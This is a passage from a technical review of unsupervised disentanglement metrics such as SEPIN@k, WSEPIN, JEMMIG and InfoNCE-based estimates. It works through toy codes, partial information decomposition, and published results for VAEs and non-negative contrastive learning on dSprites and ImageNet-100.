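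A plain average of uᵢ penalises a code for having spare dimensions, as with the silent dimensions in the first section, so Do and Tran reject it. In their example, models A and B each have 5 disentangled latents, but A also has 5 noisy ones and B has 15. Five latents are enough to capture everything in the data, so the two models are equally good, yet B always has the lower average.

They propose two remedies. SEPIN@k (from "separability" and "informativeness") sorts the dimensions by unique information and averages only the k highest values:

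SEPIN@k = (u₍₁₎ + u₍₂₎ + … + u₍ₖ₎) / k

WSEPIN keeps every dimension but weights it by its share of the total informativeness:

WSEPIN = Σᵢ ρᵢuᵢ, where ρᵢ = I(x; zᵢ) / Σⱼ I(x; zⱼ)

INDIN@k and WINDIN are the same two averages with vᵢ in place of uᵢ. If each disentangled latent in the example carries one bit that no other latent has, the results are:

| Score | Model A (10 latents) | Model B (20 latents) |
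|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| SEPIN@5 | 5/5 = 1 | 5/5 = 1 |
| SEPIN@10 | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| WSEPIN | 5 × 0.2 × 1 = 1 | 5 × 0.2 × 1 = 1 |

In WSEPIN, each useful latent has a weight of 0.2 and the noisy latents have a weight of 0. The values are in bits, so they can exceed 1. For example, a dimension with eight possible values might have 3 bits of unique information. Do and Tran also suggest dividing uᵢ by the entropy of the dimension, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 but changes what a high score means.

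Some trained models behave like this example. Do and Tran trained FactorVAEs with 65, 100 and 200 latents on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 face photographs. Each model learned between 38 and 43 informative latents, and the rest became noise. A plain average over all latents would have scored the 200-latent model about a third as high as the 65-latent one.

Other models use spare dimensions differently. An adversarial autoencoder (AAE) trains its codes to follow a fixed distribution but doesn't penalise the information in them. On CelebA, its 65 latents were all about equally informative, and Do and Tran argue that each must carry less information as their number grows. For such a model, SEPIN@k still depends on the number of latents. For example, SEPIN@5 is 1 when 12 bits are spread evenly over 12 independent dimensions and 0.5 when they are spread over 24.

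### Choosing k

SEPIN@k never rises as k grows, because each further dimension has no more unique information than the ones before it. A model scored at k = 3 has an advantage over one scored at k = 10, so k has to be the same for every model in a comparison. Setting k separately for each model, for example to its number of informative dimensions, would give the best score to a model with one excellent dimension and no other informative ones.

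Even with a common k, the ranking can depend on which k it is. Suppose that code P has three independent dimensions with 2, 0.2 and 0.2 bits of unique information, and code Q has three with 1 bit each:

| Score | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| SEPIN@1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| SEPIN@2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| SEPIN@3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| WSEPIN | 1.7 | 1.0 |

P scores higher than Q at k = 1 and k = 2, but lower at k = 3. WSEPIN avoids the choice of k. It favours P because most of the weight goes to P's best dimension, even though Q carries more information in total (3 bits against 2.4).

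If the evaluator has a rough idea of how many properties the code should separate, that number is a natural choice for k. On dSprites, a set of simple synthetic images with five factors, both the FactorVAE and the AAE used only 5 of their 10 latents, which suggests k = 5. Do and Tran report SEPIN@3, which leaves out two of those five.

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2021) used k = 1 for codes with only two dimensions. Its method trains simulated robots to move in different ways without any reward, and a two-number code selects the movement. Kim, Park and Kim took the robot's final position as x and compared their method with three others on four robots. Their method had the highest SEPIN@1, WSEPIN and total information on all four robots, for every number of bins they tried. The total is important because SEPIN@1 covers only one of the two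 dimensions, so a method could do well on it with one good dimension and one useless one.

Kim and colleagues did not try to score whether the dimensions match human concepts. They note that if the data points are spread evenly over a disc, infinitely many pairs of axes are equally good. SEPIN@k and WSEPIN would also give all of those pairs the same score, because rotating the disc doesn't change the distribution.

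### Testing the definition on small codes

Small codes show what unique information measures, because we can calculate every value by hand. Let a be the colour and b the size of the shapes from the first section. These are independent fair bits, so the four possible images are equally common. The expression a XOR b is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

| Code | I(x; z) | I(x; z₋ᵢ) for each i | uᵢ for each i | WSEPIN |
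|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (a, a) | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (a, a, b) | 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| One-hot, 4 dimensions | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One-hot, last dimension removed | 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (a, a XOR b) | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (a, b, a XOR b) | 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

**Duplicates.** In the code (a, a, b), deleting either copy of a loses nothing, so u₁ = u₂ = 2 − 2 = 0. Both copies score zero even though each represents colour and a user could read or edit either one. Each copy is dispensable only while the other remains, so deleting both because of their zero scores would lose colour.

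An imperfect copy also reduces the unique information of the dimension it copies. Suppose the second dimension repeats a but is wrong one time in ten. On its own it has 0.53 bits about the image, so the first dimension's unique information falls from 1 bit to 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. The copy has no unique information, because it adds nothing to the exact value.

In other settings, this behaviour is intended. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) uses conditional information to measure how much each input feature contributes to a model's predictions. Its score is zero for a feature that is exactly redundant given a small set of closely related features, and its advantage over other importance measures was clearest in experiments with near-duplicate features. A zero for a duplicate is correct when deciding which single feature a model could do without, but misleading when deciding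 whether a code has a clean dimension for colour.

One alternative is to share the credit between the copies. *What makes you unique?* (2021) does this with a uniqueness score based on Shapley values, which averages the entropy a variable adds over every order in which the variables could arrive. For a variable with one duplicate and one other companion, the formula is

φ₁ = ⅓ H(z₁) + ⅙ H(z₁ | z₂)

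where z₂ is the companion. For (a, a, b), each copy of a gets ⅓ + ⅙ = 0.5 bits and b gets 1 bit. However, Shapley values always add up to the total, so their plain average is just the entropy of the code divided by its length. The rotated code from the first section, in which both dimensions mix colour and size, gets 1 bit per dimension, the same as the ideal code. Sharing the credit fixes the problem with duplicates but removes the penalty for overlap.

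A one-hot code has one dimension per kind of image. The four-dimensional code for the shapes in the first section is an example, and it carries 2 bits. If its first dimension is deleted, the other three still identify the kind of image, because they are all zero only when the missing one was 1. The same holds for the other dimensions, so uᵢ = 2 − 2 = 0 for every dimension, and SEPIN@k is 0 at every k.

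Permanently deleting the last dimension leaves a code that still carries 2 bits, but every remaining dimension is now needed. Without the first, the first and fourth kinds of image look the same. These two kinds make up half of the images, and telling them apart takes 1 bit, so u₁ = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. WSEPIN rises from 0 to 0.5 although the three remaining dimensions have the same values as before. The gain shrinks as the number of kinds grows. For n equally common kinds, each remaining dimension gets 2/n bits, which is 0.002 bits for 1,000 kinds.

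A milder version of this affects TopK autoencoders. If exactly k latents are active for every input, the number of other active latents determines whether a given latent is active. Only its exact value can then add information that the others don't contain.

The codes (a, b) and (a, a XOR b) get the same label-free scores. Each carries 2 bits, and removing either dimension leaves 1, so every uᵢ is 2 − 1 = 1. The INDIN variants are also equal for the two codes, because a and a XOR b are independent. But the second dimension of the XOR code depends on both factors. If a is a shape's colour and b is its size, changing only the colour changes both dimensions, and the second dimension alone gives no information about either factor. MIG, which uses labels, is 1 for (a, b) and 0.5 for (a, a XOR b).

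No choice of k or weights would help. You can divide four equally common images into two pairs in three ways (by a, by b or by a XOR b), and any two of these divisions identify the image. Unique information depends only on which images a dimension groups together and how common they are, not on what they look like. People see "red" as a natural group and "small red or large blue" as an unnatural one, but the score is calculated without that information.

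The failure depends on how common the factor values are. If only one image in ten has b = 1 and a is still a fair bit, b has 0.47 bits of entropy. The dimensions of the code (a, b) then have 1 and 0.47 bits of unique information, for a plain average of 0.73. The dimensions of (a, a XOR b) overlap, so each has only 0.47 bits of unique information and the average drops to 0.47. Unique information can therefore detect some mixing, including in the rotated code, whose dimensions have 0.5 bits each, but it misses mixtures whose dimensions are independent.

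Adding a XOR b to the ideal code as a third dimension has the opposite effect. In (a, b, a XOR b), any two dimensions are independent, so a test that compares dimensions only in pairs would find no overlap. But any two together determine the third, so every uᵢ is 0, even though the code contains the ideal one.

### What unique information includes

Partial information decomposition (PID), introduced by Williams and Beer in 2010, is a theory of how several sources share information about a target. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its main distinction, between redundant and synergistic information, with two letters. If both letters contain the same message, the information is redundant. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is synergistic, because neither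 letter is any use alone.

With dimension i as one source and the rest of the code as the other, PID divides the information about x into four parts. R is the redundant part, Uᵢ belongs only to dimension i, U₋ᵢ belongs only to the rest, and S is the synergy:

I(x; zᵢ) = R + Uᵢ

I(x; z₋ᵢ) = R + U₋ᵢ

I(x; z) = R + Uᵢ + U₋ᵢ + S

Subtracting the second line from the third gives uᵢ = Uᵢ + S. Do and Tran's quantity therefore includes synergy as well as the information that dimension i holds by itself. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, describe this quantity as an upper bound on unique information in the PID sense.

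In an extreme case, a noisy encoder tosses a fair coin n for each image and outputs (a XOR n, n). Each dimension alone is random and has no information about the image, so R and Uᵢ are both 0. Together they reveal a, so uᵢ = 1 − 0 = 1 for both dimensions, and all of it is synergy. SEPIN@2 is therefore 1, the same as for the ideal code, though neither dimension is informative alone. The INDIN variant correctly gives this code a score of 0, since vᵢ = 0 − 0 = 0. WSEPIN is undefined because the total informativeness in the weights is 0.

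For the code (a, a XOR b), the synergy appears only when the target is a factor. Neither dimension alone gives any information about b, but the two together determine it, so the whole bit of information about b is synergy. If the target is the image, PID cannot distinguish this code from (a, b) either. In both codes, two independent bits jointly identify one of four images, which is known in PID research as the two-bit copy.

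They also disagree about how to divide those 2 bits. As Liardi and colleagues recount, Williams and Beer's original measure assigns 1 bit of redundancy to the two independent sources, which many researchers found absurd. Several later measures set it to 0. There are now at least 19 proposals and no consensus. *Explicit Formula for Partial Information Decomposition* (2024), for example, defines the unique part directly and subtracts it from the conditional information to get synergy. The definition of uᵢ uses only standard mutual information, so this dispute does not affect it.

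Tokui and Sato avoid choosing a measure by calculating bounds that hold for all of them, but they need labels to do so, because their targets are the factors. Their score, UniBound, uses a lower bound on the unique part. For each factor yₖ, it takes the dimension with the largest value of

[I(yₖ; zᵢ) − I(yₖ; z₋ᵢ)] / H(yₖ)

replaces negative values with 0, and averages over the factors. For (a, b, a XOR b), MIG is a perfect 1, because only one dimension has any information about each factor on its own. UniBound is 0, because the other two dimensions together also determine the factor. Whether 0 is the fairer score depends on the use. The first two dimensions are still easy to read, but someone who wanted to remove colour from the code would have to deal with the third as well.

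### Results on trained VAEs

Do and Tran tested their scores on dSprites with FactorVAEs and beta-VAEs. The 737,280 images vary in shape (3 values), scale (6), rotation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). They trained four models for each setting, each with 10 latents.

As expected, raising β reduced both the total information in the code and the average informativeness of a latent, while FactorVAE's penalty on total correlation barely affected the total information. Beta-VAEs with a large β also had the least overlap between latents, but overlap alone is a poor criterion because a latent can have low overlap just by being noisy. In the FactorVAEs, the noisy latents had almost no overlap, while the informative ones overlapped considerably.

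Beta-VAEs with β = 10 scored highest on WSEPIN and SEPIN@3, which both take the two properties into account. Their informative latents held large amounts of information that no other latent shared. But when Do and Tran varied one latent at a time and looked at the resulting images, some of those latents did not correspond to any true factor. The FactorVAE latents held less information of their own but usually followed the true factors more closely. FactorVAEs also did better on the labelled scores, where even their worst group clearly beat the best group of beta-VAEs, which was again the one with β = 10.

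Do and Tran conclude that a proper evaluation of disentanglement should use the true factors, but they recommend WSEPIN for data without labels. Their results partly support this recommendation. The labelled and unlabelled scores gave the same best value of β among the beta-VAEs, but conflicting results when comparing two kinds of model.

Tokui and Sato's experiments suggest one reason for this. They trained VAEs with six latents on the same images and estimated the PID parts for each factor. Their FactorVAE encoded four of the five factors redundantly, and their beta-VAE encoded four synergistically. Redundancy lowers uᵢ and synergy raises it, so these patterns would favour the beta-VAE on SEPIN@k. This explanation is tentative because their targets were the factors, not the whole image, and their models had different settings. Their results also qualify the praise for FactorVAE. It had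 a higher MIG than the beta-VAE but a low UniBound, because its best latents matched the factors well but other latents jointly contained much of the same information.

Information about the whole code is also hard to estimate. Do and Tran did it by sampling, which requires multiplying the encoder's densities over all the latents. When they trained beta-VAEs with 5, 10, 15 and 20 latents, some estimates of uᵢ were negative at 15 and 20, although the true value cannot be. The estimated total information also fell as they added latents. They were not sure why, but suggest that the products become too small for the computer to represent accurately, or that the estimate can no longer distinguish the codes of one image from those of all images. Their main comparison used 10 latents, which avoided the worst of this. But a comparison of 10 latents with 20, which SEPIN@k was designed to make fair,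 would have been unreliable with this estimator.

### Do and Tran's scores for labelled data

For data with labels, Do and Tran propose two scores based on MIG. One, RMIG (robust MIG), uses the same gap as MIG but doesn't divide it by the factor's entropy, and it estimates the gap differently. MIG requires knowing how the factors generate the images, which is realistic only for synthetic data. RMIG starts from the images and uses each one's label or a classifier's probabilities, so it also works for photographs and continuous factors. RMIG and MIG give almost the same values on dSprites.

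RMIG inherits MIG's failure to notice when the best dimension also captures other factors. MIG-sup, from *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* (2020), is one remedy. Do and Tran's is JEMMIG (joint entropy minus mutual information gap), for which lower is better:

JEMMIG(yₖ) = H(z₍₁₎, yₖ) − I(z₍₁₎; yₖ) + I(z₍₂₎; yₖ)

As in MIG, z₍₁₎ is the dimension most informative about the factor and z₍₂₎ the runner-up. The first two terms together equal H(z₍₁₎ | yₖ) + H(yₖ | z₍₁₎), the uncertainty about the dimension given the factor plus the uncertainty about the factor given the dimension. JEMMIG is therefore 0 only if z₍₁₎ and the factor determine each other and the runner-up has no information about the factor. For the code (a + 2b, 0), which had a perfect MIG in the previous section, JEMMIG is 1 bit because one dimension stores both factors and knowing the colour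 leaves the size undetermined. It is also 1 bit for (a, a XOR b), the average of 0 bits for colour and 2 bits for size.

JEMMIG's drawback is that it depends on how finely the evaluator divides a continuous dimension into bins. More bins increase the entropy and worsen the score, though Do and Tran found that the ranking of models stayed the same. A factor with few values also scores worse. With 100 bins, the FactorVAE had nearly equal RMIG for scale and horizontal position, but its normalised JEMMIG was 0.34 for scale, which has 6 values, and 0.29 for position, which has 32.

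The RMIG values for each factor in dSprites, divided by the factor's entropy, show which ones each model separated:

| Model | Shape | Scale | Rotation | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| AAE | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The FactorVAE scored highest on all five factors, but it separated only scale and position well, not shape or rotation. Scores were far lower on CelebA, where the factors are 40 yes-or-no attributes. Do and Tran list individual scores for six of these attributes. The FactorVAE scored 0.17 on bangs, 0.10 on smiling and below 0.05 on the other four, while the beta-VAE and the AAE stayed below 0.04 on all six. Do and Tran point out that attributes of real faces are correlated, as beards and short hair are in men, so latents that are trained towards independence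 can't match all of them at once.

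## Estimating and reading SEPIN@k on image features

Do and Tran could calculate SEPIN@k because a VAE's encoder gives a probability distribution for every dimension. An encoder trained by contrastive learning outputs one fixed vector per image, so the evaluator has to estimate the mutual information another way. Wang and colleagues did this to compare NCL, their non-negative method, with ordinary contrastive learning. They trained both on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, using the same network and SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. The codes they scored have 2,048 dimensions and come from the projector, a small network that follows the main encoder during training.

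### The InfoNCE estimate

The InfoNCE loss from the first section works like a matching test, in which the encoder has to pick out x⁺, the second version of image x, from N candidates:

L = −E log [exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / Σⱼ exp(f(x)·f(xⱼ))]

The sum runs over all N candidates, and the fraction is the probability that goes to x⁺. A useless code gives every candidate a probability of 1/N, so L = log N. A perfect code gives x⁺ a probability of 1, so L = 0. The amount by which L falls below log N is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two versions:

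I ≥ log N − L

*Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) includes a proof of this inequality, with the batch size as N.

Do and Tran's definition covers all the information a code carries about the image, whereas InfoNCE measures only the information that helps to match the two versions. If the random alterations change the colours, a dimension that records the exact colour helps little with matching, so its estimated information is low.

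The bound is also loose. With 256 candidates it can't exceed log₂ 256 = 8 bits, however much information the code carries. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that it stays below the true value for any finite number of candidates N, even when log N is larger than that value. For a code that identifies the four kinds of shape from the first section, the true value is 2 bits, but the best possible InfoNCE estimate is 1.32 bits with 4 candidates and 1.97 bits with 64. Ryu and colleagues conclude that InfoNCE isn't a valid estimator of mutual information, although it is popular because its estimates vary little between samples.

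### Removing one dimension

Wang and colleagues start from the formula for unique information in the previous section, I(x; z) − I(x; z₋ᵢ). They estimate the first term from the full code and the second from the code without dimension i. The log N terms cancel, so the estimate is the increase in the loss when the dimension is removed:

uᵢ ≈ L(f without dimension i) − L(f)

The formula in their appendix has the opposite sign. It sets the information equal to the loss itself:

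I(x; f(x)) ≈ −E log [exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / (exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) + (1/M) Σ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)))]

Here the xᵢ⁻ are M other images. A code that matches the two versions better has a lower loss, so by this formula it would have less information. A useful dimension would get a negative score, and the top k would be the dimensions that help least or do the most harm. The README of the released code, PKU-ML's *non_neg* (2024), lists evaluations of class consistency, sparsity and image retrieval but not SEPIN, so it doesn't show which sign the calculation used. The published averages are positive, which with the printed sign could happen only if removing a typical dimension made matching easier, so the calculation probably used the correct sign.

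The factor 1/M is also odd because it applies only to the other images, so x⁺ counts as much as all of them together. A useless code then has a loss of log 2 for any M, and a perfect code has a loss of 0. The whole code can therefore improve on a useless one by at most 1 bit, which is very little for photographs from 100 classes. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the maximum value of their estimate is much lower than with standard InfoNCE.

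### Why the difference is not a bound

Wang and colleagues say their estimate uses the InfoNCE lower bound. But the estimate is a difference between two terms, and it isn't a lower bound even if both terms are. If the first term is too low by 3 bits and the second by 2, the difference is too low by 1 bit. If the errors are swapped, it is too high by 1 bit. *Predicting Declension Class from Form and Meaning* (2020), a linguistics paper, makes the same point about a quantity it computes by subtracting one such approximation from another.

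The ceiling of log N can make the estimated difference far too small. Suppose a code distinguishes 4,096 equally common kinds of image (12 bits), but only 2,048 (11 bits) without one of its dimensions. That dimension has 1 bit of unique information. With 256 candidates, the ceiling is 8 bits, and the best possible InfoNCE estimates are 7.94 bits for the full code and 7.88 bits without the dimension, so the dimension appears to have only 0.06 bits of unique information.

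The difference can also be too large. Suppose both dimensions of a code hold the same fair bit, written as −1 or 1, and the two versions of an image always agree on it. Neither dimension has any unique information. But the inner product of two matching codes is 2 with both dimensions and 1 with only one, so removing a copy makes the test's predictions less confident. With a very large number of candidates, the estimate is 0.974 bits for the full code and 0.817 bits for a single copy. The score therefore assigns each copy 0.157 bits of unique information. This happens because the estimate uses plain inner products for both codes. Multiplying the remaining copy by √2 would restore the original inner products and reduce the score to 0.

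This error matters for NCL in particular. Wang and colleagues prove that if every image belongs to exactly one hidden class, an ideal NCL code is one-hot, and the exact SEPIN@k of a one-hot code is 0 at every k. But the inner-product estimate is positive for the same code. With four equally common classes and values of 0 and 1, the estimate is 0.23 bits for every dimension. Real NCL codes aren't exactly one-hot, but a high estimate for NCL doesn't imply a high exact score.

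Ryu and colleagues propose a better estimator, InfoNCE-anchor, which adds "none of the candidates" as a possible answer to the matching test. This fixes the scale of the learned similarity, which standard InfoNCE leaves undetermined, so the evaluator can calculate the mutual information directly from its definition. It gave the most accurate estimates in their experiments. Using it for SEPIN@k would take a lot of computation, however, because the evaluator would have to train a similarity function for the full code and another for each of the 2,048 shortened codes. The difference between two such estimates still wouldn't be a bound, though its error should be smaller.

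### Results on ImageNet-100

Duan, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Spectral Decomposition*, repeated the comparison with a third model, contrastive non-negative factor analysis (CNFA). CNFA resembles NCL, but its encoder outputs a probability distribution for each dimension instead of a fixed number. Training pulls these distributions towards a gamma distribution, which has only positive values and favours small ones. The table combines the results of both papers, multiplied by 100 as in the originals:

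| Score | Ordinary contrastive learning | NCL | CNFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPIN@1 | 0.88 | 7.43 | – |
| SEPIN@10 | 0.79 | 5.93 | 6.06 |
| SEPIN@100 | 0.69 | 3.87 | 4.32 |
| SEPIN@1000 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| SEPIN@all | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Duan and colleagues report the same values as Wang and colleagues for the first two models wherever both papers give them, except for NCL at k = 100, which Duan and colleagues list as 3.84 instead of 3.87.

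NCL scores more than eight times as high as the ordinary model at k = 1 and almost six times as high at k = 100, but the two are practically equal over all dimensions. Wang and colleagues write that NCL is much better "in all top-k dimensions" and attribute the larger advantage at small k to noisy dimensions in the learned code. Noise would explain why the average falls as k grows, but not why the two models have practically the same average over all dimensions, since a model with better leading dimensions and the same amount of noise would still average higher.

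Multiplying each mean by k gives the total for the top k dimensions, and subtracting one total from the next gives the average for each band of the ranking:

| Rank of dimension | Mean, ordinary | Mean, NCL | Share of total, ordinary | Share of total, NCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.79 | 5.93 | 0.8% | 6.0% |
| 11–100 | 0.68 | 3.64 | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 101–1,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 48.9% | 56.3% |
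| 1,001–2,048 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 43.9% | 4.4% |

The top 100 dimensions hold about 39% of the total for NCL and 7% for the ordinary model. In the lower half of the ranking, the ordinary model's dimensions average about 0.40, roughly ten times NCL's 0.04. The NCL figure is rough because it comes from the difference between two rounded totals, but rounding could not bring it close to 0.40. On the table's scale, the overall totals are 963 for the ordinary model and 983 for NCL. This 2% difference is no larger than the variation between training runs, since SEPIN@all has a standard deviation of 0.01 for both models.

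Duan and colleagues report that CNFA scores higher than NCL at every k, but the gain is clear only at k = 100, where it is about 12%. At k = 10 the difference of 0.13 is close to NCL's standard deviation of 0.12, and at k = 1000 the difference is only 0.01. They also trained a version with Gaussian distributions, which allow negative values, but give no SEPIN results for it. Those results would have helped show whether probability distributions raise the score by themselves or only in combination with non-negative values.

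### What the top-k average measures

Neither paper explains why the totals are so close. The following first-order approximation, which comes from neither of them, suggests a reason.

Multiply the contribution of dimension i to every inner product by a weight t. At t = 1 the code is complete, and at t = 0 the dimension is gone. If the change is small, the InfoNCE estimate falls by approximately its slope at t = 1. The slope has two parts. The similarity to the true match changes at the rate fᵢ(x)fᵢ(x⁺). The logarithm of the sum over candidates changes at the rate fᵢ(x)mᵢ(x), where m(x) is the weighted mean of the candidates' codes:

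m(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ f(xⱼ), where wⱼ = exp(f(x)·f(xⱼ)) / Σₗ exp(f(x)·f(xₗ))

These are the softmax weights, so the candidates most similar to x count most. The contribution of dimension i is the difference between the two parts:

cᵢ = E[fᵢ(x)(fᵢ(x⁺) − mᵢ(x))]

A dimension contributes a lot if it is active for an image and has a similar value for the second version of that image, but a lower value for the images most easily confused with it. A dimension with the same value for every image contributes 0, because x⁺ then equals the weighted mean. The factor 1/M in the printed formula changes the weights but not the form of the result.

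Adding up the contributions of all dimensions gives

Σᵢ cᵢ = E[f(x)·(f(x⁺) − m(x))]

This is an inner product between vectors. Rotating every code in the same way also rotates m(x), but leaves the weights wⱼ and the total unchanged. To this approximation, SEPIN@all depends on how well the code as a whole matches the two versions and on the number of dimensions, but not on the choice of axes.

Exact unique information can detect a rotation, as it did for the rotated code in the first section. The estimate loses this ability because it adds up similarities without checking whether two dimensions carry the same information.

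A rotation can, however, change how the total is divided among the dimensions. Suppose that the contributions of an eight-dimensional code are 4, 3, 1 and five zeros, and that its dimensions don't interact (the matrix A defined below has zeros off its diagonal). Now rotate the code with an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all 1/√8 or −1/√8. Each new dimension receives one eighth of every old contribution, so all eight contributions become 1:

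| Mean of top k | Contributions 4, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Contributions 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 4 | 1 |
| k = 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| k = 3 | 2.67 | 1 |
| k = 8 | 1 | 1 |

The two codes carry the same information, yet the first scores four times as high at k = 1 and no higher when k covers the whole code. The published scores follow the same pattern. On this account, SEPIN@k measures how much of the matching ability is concentrated in a few dimensions.

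### The axes with the highest score

Concentration would be a good sign of disentanglement if the most concentrated axes were always the ones that match the factors. To find the most concentrated axes, put the contributions on the diagonal of a matrix:

C = E[f(x)(f(x⁺) − m(x))ᵀ],  A = (C + Cᵀ)/2

The second step makes the matrix symmetric without changing its diagonal. Rotating the codes by R turns A into RARᵀ. By Ky Fan's theorem, the sum of k diagonal entries is at most the sum of the k largest eigenvalues of A for any choice of perpendicular axes. The principal axes, which are the eigenvectors of A, reach this maximum for every k at once.

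The calculation involves no factors, so the principal axes need not match any. Suppose that one axis of a code follows colour, another follows size, and each contributes 2. If large objects are often red, the two axes also predict each other, and A might be

| | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 2 | 1 |
| Size | 1 | 2 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 3 and 1, and its principal axes are the sum and the difference of colour and size (each divided by √2). Rotating the code onto these axes raises the top-1 score from 2 to 3, although both dimensions now mix the two factors. If the off-diagonal entries were 0, every rotation of the code would have a top-1 score of 2, so the score couldn't distinguish the separate code from its rotations.

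The published totals seem too large for the first-order approximation to explain. The contributions cᵢ can't add up to more than the InfoNCE estimate gains over a useless code, which is at most 0.69 nats with the printed formula and log N with standard InfoNCE, where N is the number of candidates per image. Dividing the published totals by 100, to undo the scaling, gives 9.6 for the ordinary model and 9.8 for NCL. Even if these are in nats and come from standard InfoNCE, the first-order total could reach 9.6 only with about 15,000 candidates per image. The totals may be this large because some dimensions strongly affect the similarities, since the actual loss from removing such a dimension can be much larger than cᵢ and is never smaller. The calculation may also have differed from the printed formula. The approximation can therefore explain the pattern of the results but not their size, and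 the published values aren't safe to read as amounts of information in nats or bits.

It also assumes that the evaluator does not rescale the codes after removing a dimension. SimCLR normally compares codes by cosine similarity, which rescales each one to length 1. If the evaluator rescaled the codes again after the removal, the contributions would add up to about 0. A published SEPIN value is therefore hard to reproduce without knowing whether the codes were rescaled, what factor the inner products were multiplied by and how many candidates there were.

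### Are NCL's leading dimensions useful?

Wang and colleagues provide other evidence that NCL's leading dimensions are useful. They ranked all 2,048 by expected activation, the average value of a dimension after rescaling each code to length 1, and kept the top 512. They then trained a linear classifier on the selected dimensions, used them to retrieve images of the same class, and trained another classifier on a version of the data set with altered textures. Retrieval scores are mean average precision over the ten closest images, in percent:

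| Dimensions used | Classifier accuracy, ordinary | Classifier accuracy, NCL | Retrieval, ordinary | Retrieval, NCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8% | 68.9% | 10.9 | 14.2 |
| Random 512 | 66.2% | 64.3% | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| Top 512 by activation | 66.5% | 68.9% | 10.2 | 14.2 |

NCL loses nothing on either task when only the most active quarter of its dimensions is kept. On the altered images, its accuracy drops only from 19.9% to 19.8%. Keeping a random quarter instead lowers classifier accuracy by 4.6 percentage points for NCL but only 0.6 for the ordinary model. This fits the SEPIN results, because when only a few dimensions are important, a random quarter misses most of them, whereas little is lost when all dimensions are about equally important.

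The retrieval results with all 2,048 dimensions also show that NCL is more than a rotated version of the ordinary model, even though the two have similar SEPIN@all scores. Rotation doesn't affect cosine similarity, so it could not have raised the retrieval score from 10.9 to 14.2.

But useful dimensions aren't necessarily disentangled. A linear classifier can combine all 512 selected dimensions, so it would do just as well if they were rotated among themselves. Wang and colleagues also selected the dimensions by expected activation instead of SEPIN, and they do not report how closely the two rankings agree. A dimension that is strongly active for every image would rank high by activation but have a contribution of 0.

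The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the ordinary model, because it selects individual dimensions and that model's axes are arbitrary. A fairer baseline would rotate the ordinary code onto its principal axes before keeping the top 512. One of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests that this could make a large difference. They trained both methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used class labels to choose the matching pairs. NCL's activity was mostly in its first ten dimensions, one for each class, while the ordinary model's dimensions were all about equally active. Yet the eigenvalues of the ordinary code dropped to small values before the tenth, even sooner than NCL's. The ordinary code was thus concentrated in a few directions that didn't line up with its dimensions.

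These results all concern the projector's output. For most other tasks, Wang and colleagues follow the usual practice of discarding the projector and using the main encoder's output, so the SEPIN scores don't describe the representation that most users of the network would work with. On the encoder's output, the ordinary model's classifier accuracy is 68.7% and NCL's is 69.4%, a smaller gap than on the projector's output.

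### The result with labelled factors

To check their results against known factors, Wang and colleagues also trained both methods on dSprites and computed MIG. NCL again scored higher, at 0.065 compared with 0.037 for the ordinary model, but both scores are close to 0 on a scale that goes up to 1. In Do and Tran's tests on the same images, the corresponding values, averaged over the five factors, ranged from 0.19 for the AAE to 0.49 for the FactorVAE.

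Wang and colleagues suggest that SimCLR's random alterations may not suit dSprites. This is plausible because random cropping and enlarging change a shape's scale and position, so training favors features that don't vary with these factors.

NCL's theory would also predict a low MIG. The ideal code has one dimension for each hidden class, and a class can be a combination of factor values. For the four kinds of shape, this is the one-hot code, whose dimensions are all equally informative about colour and about size, so its MIG is 0. The uniqueness theorem for NCL guarantees that the axes match the hidden classes, not that colour and size each have a separate dimension.

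MIG may also be unsuitable for codes like these. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* reports that existing scores fail to give meaningful results for high-dimensional codes, and that contrastive methods that don't use other images for comparison can learn a well-disentangled subset of dimensions. When a code has many dimensions, each factor is more likely to have a second dimension almost as informative about it as the best one, which is enough to bring MIG near 0. The dSprites result is therefore weak evidence against NCL, and it is also weak evidence for NCL because the difference of 0.028 comes without any measure of variation between training runs.

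### Use in 2025 and 2026

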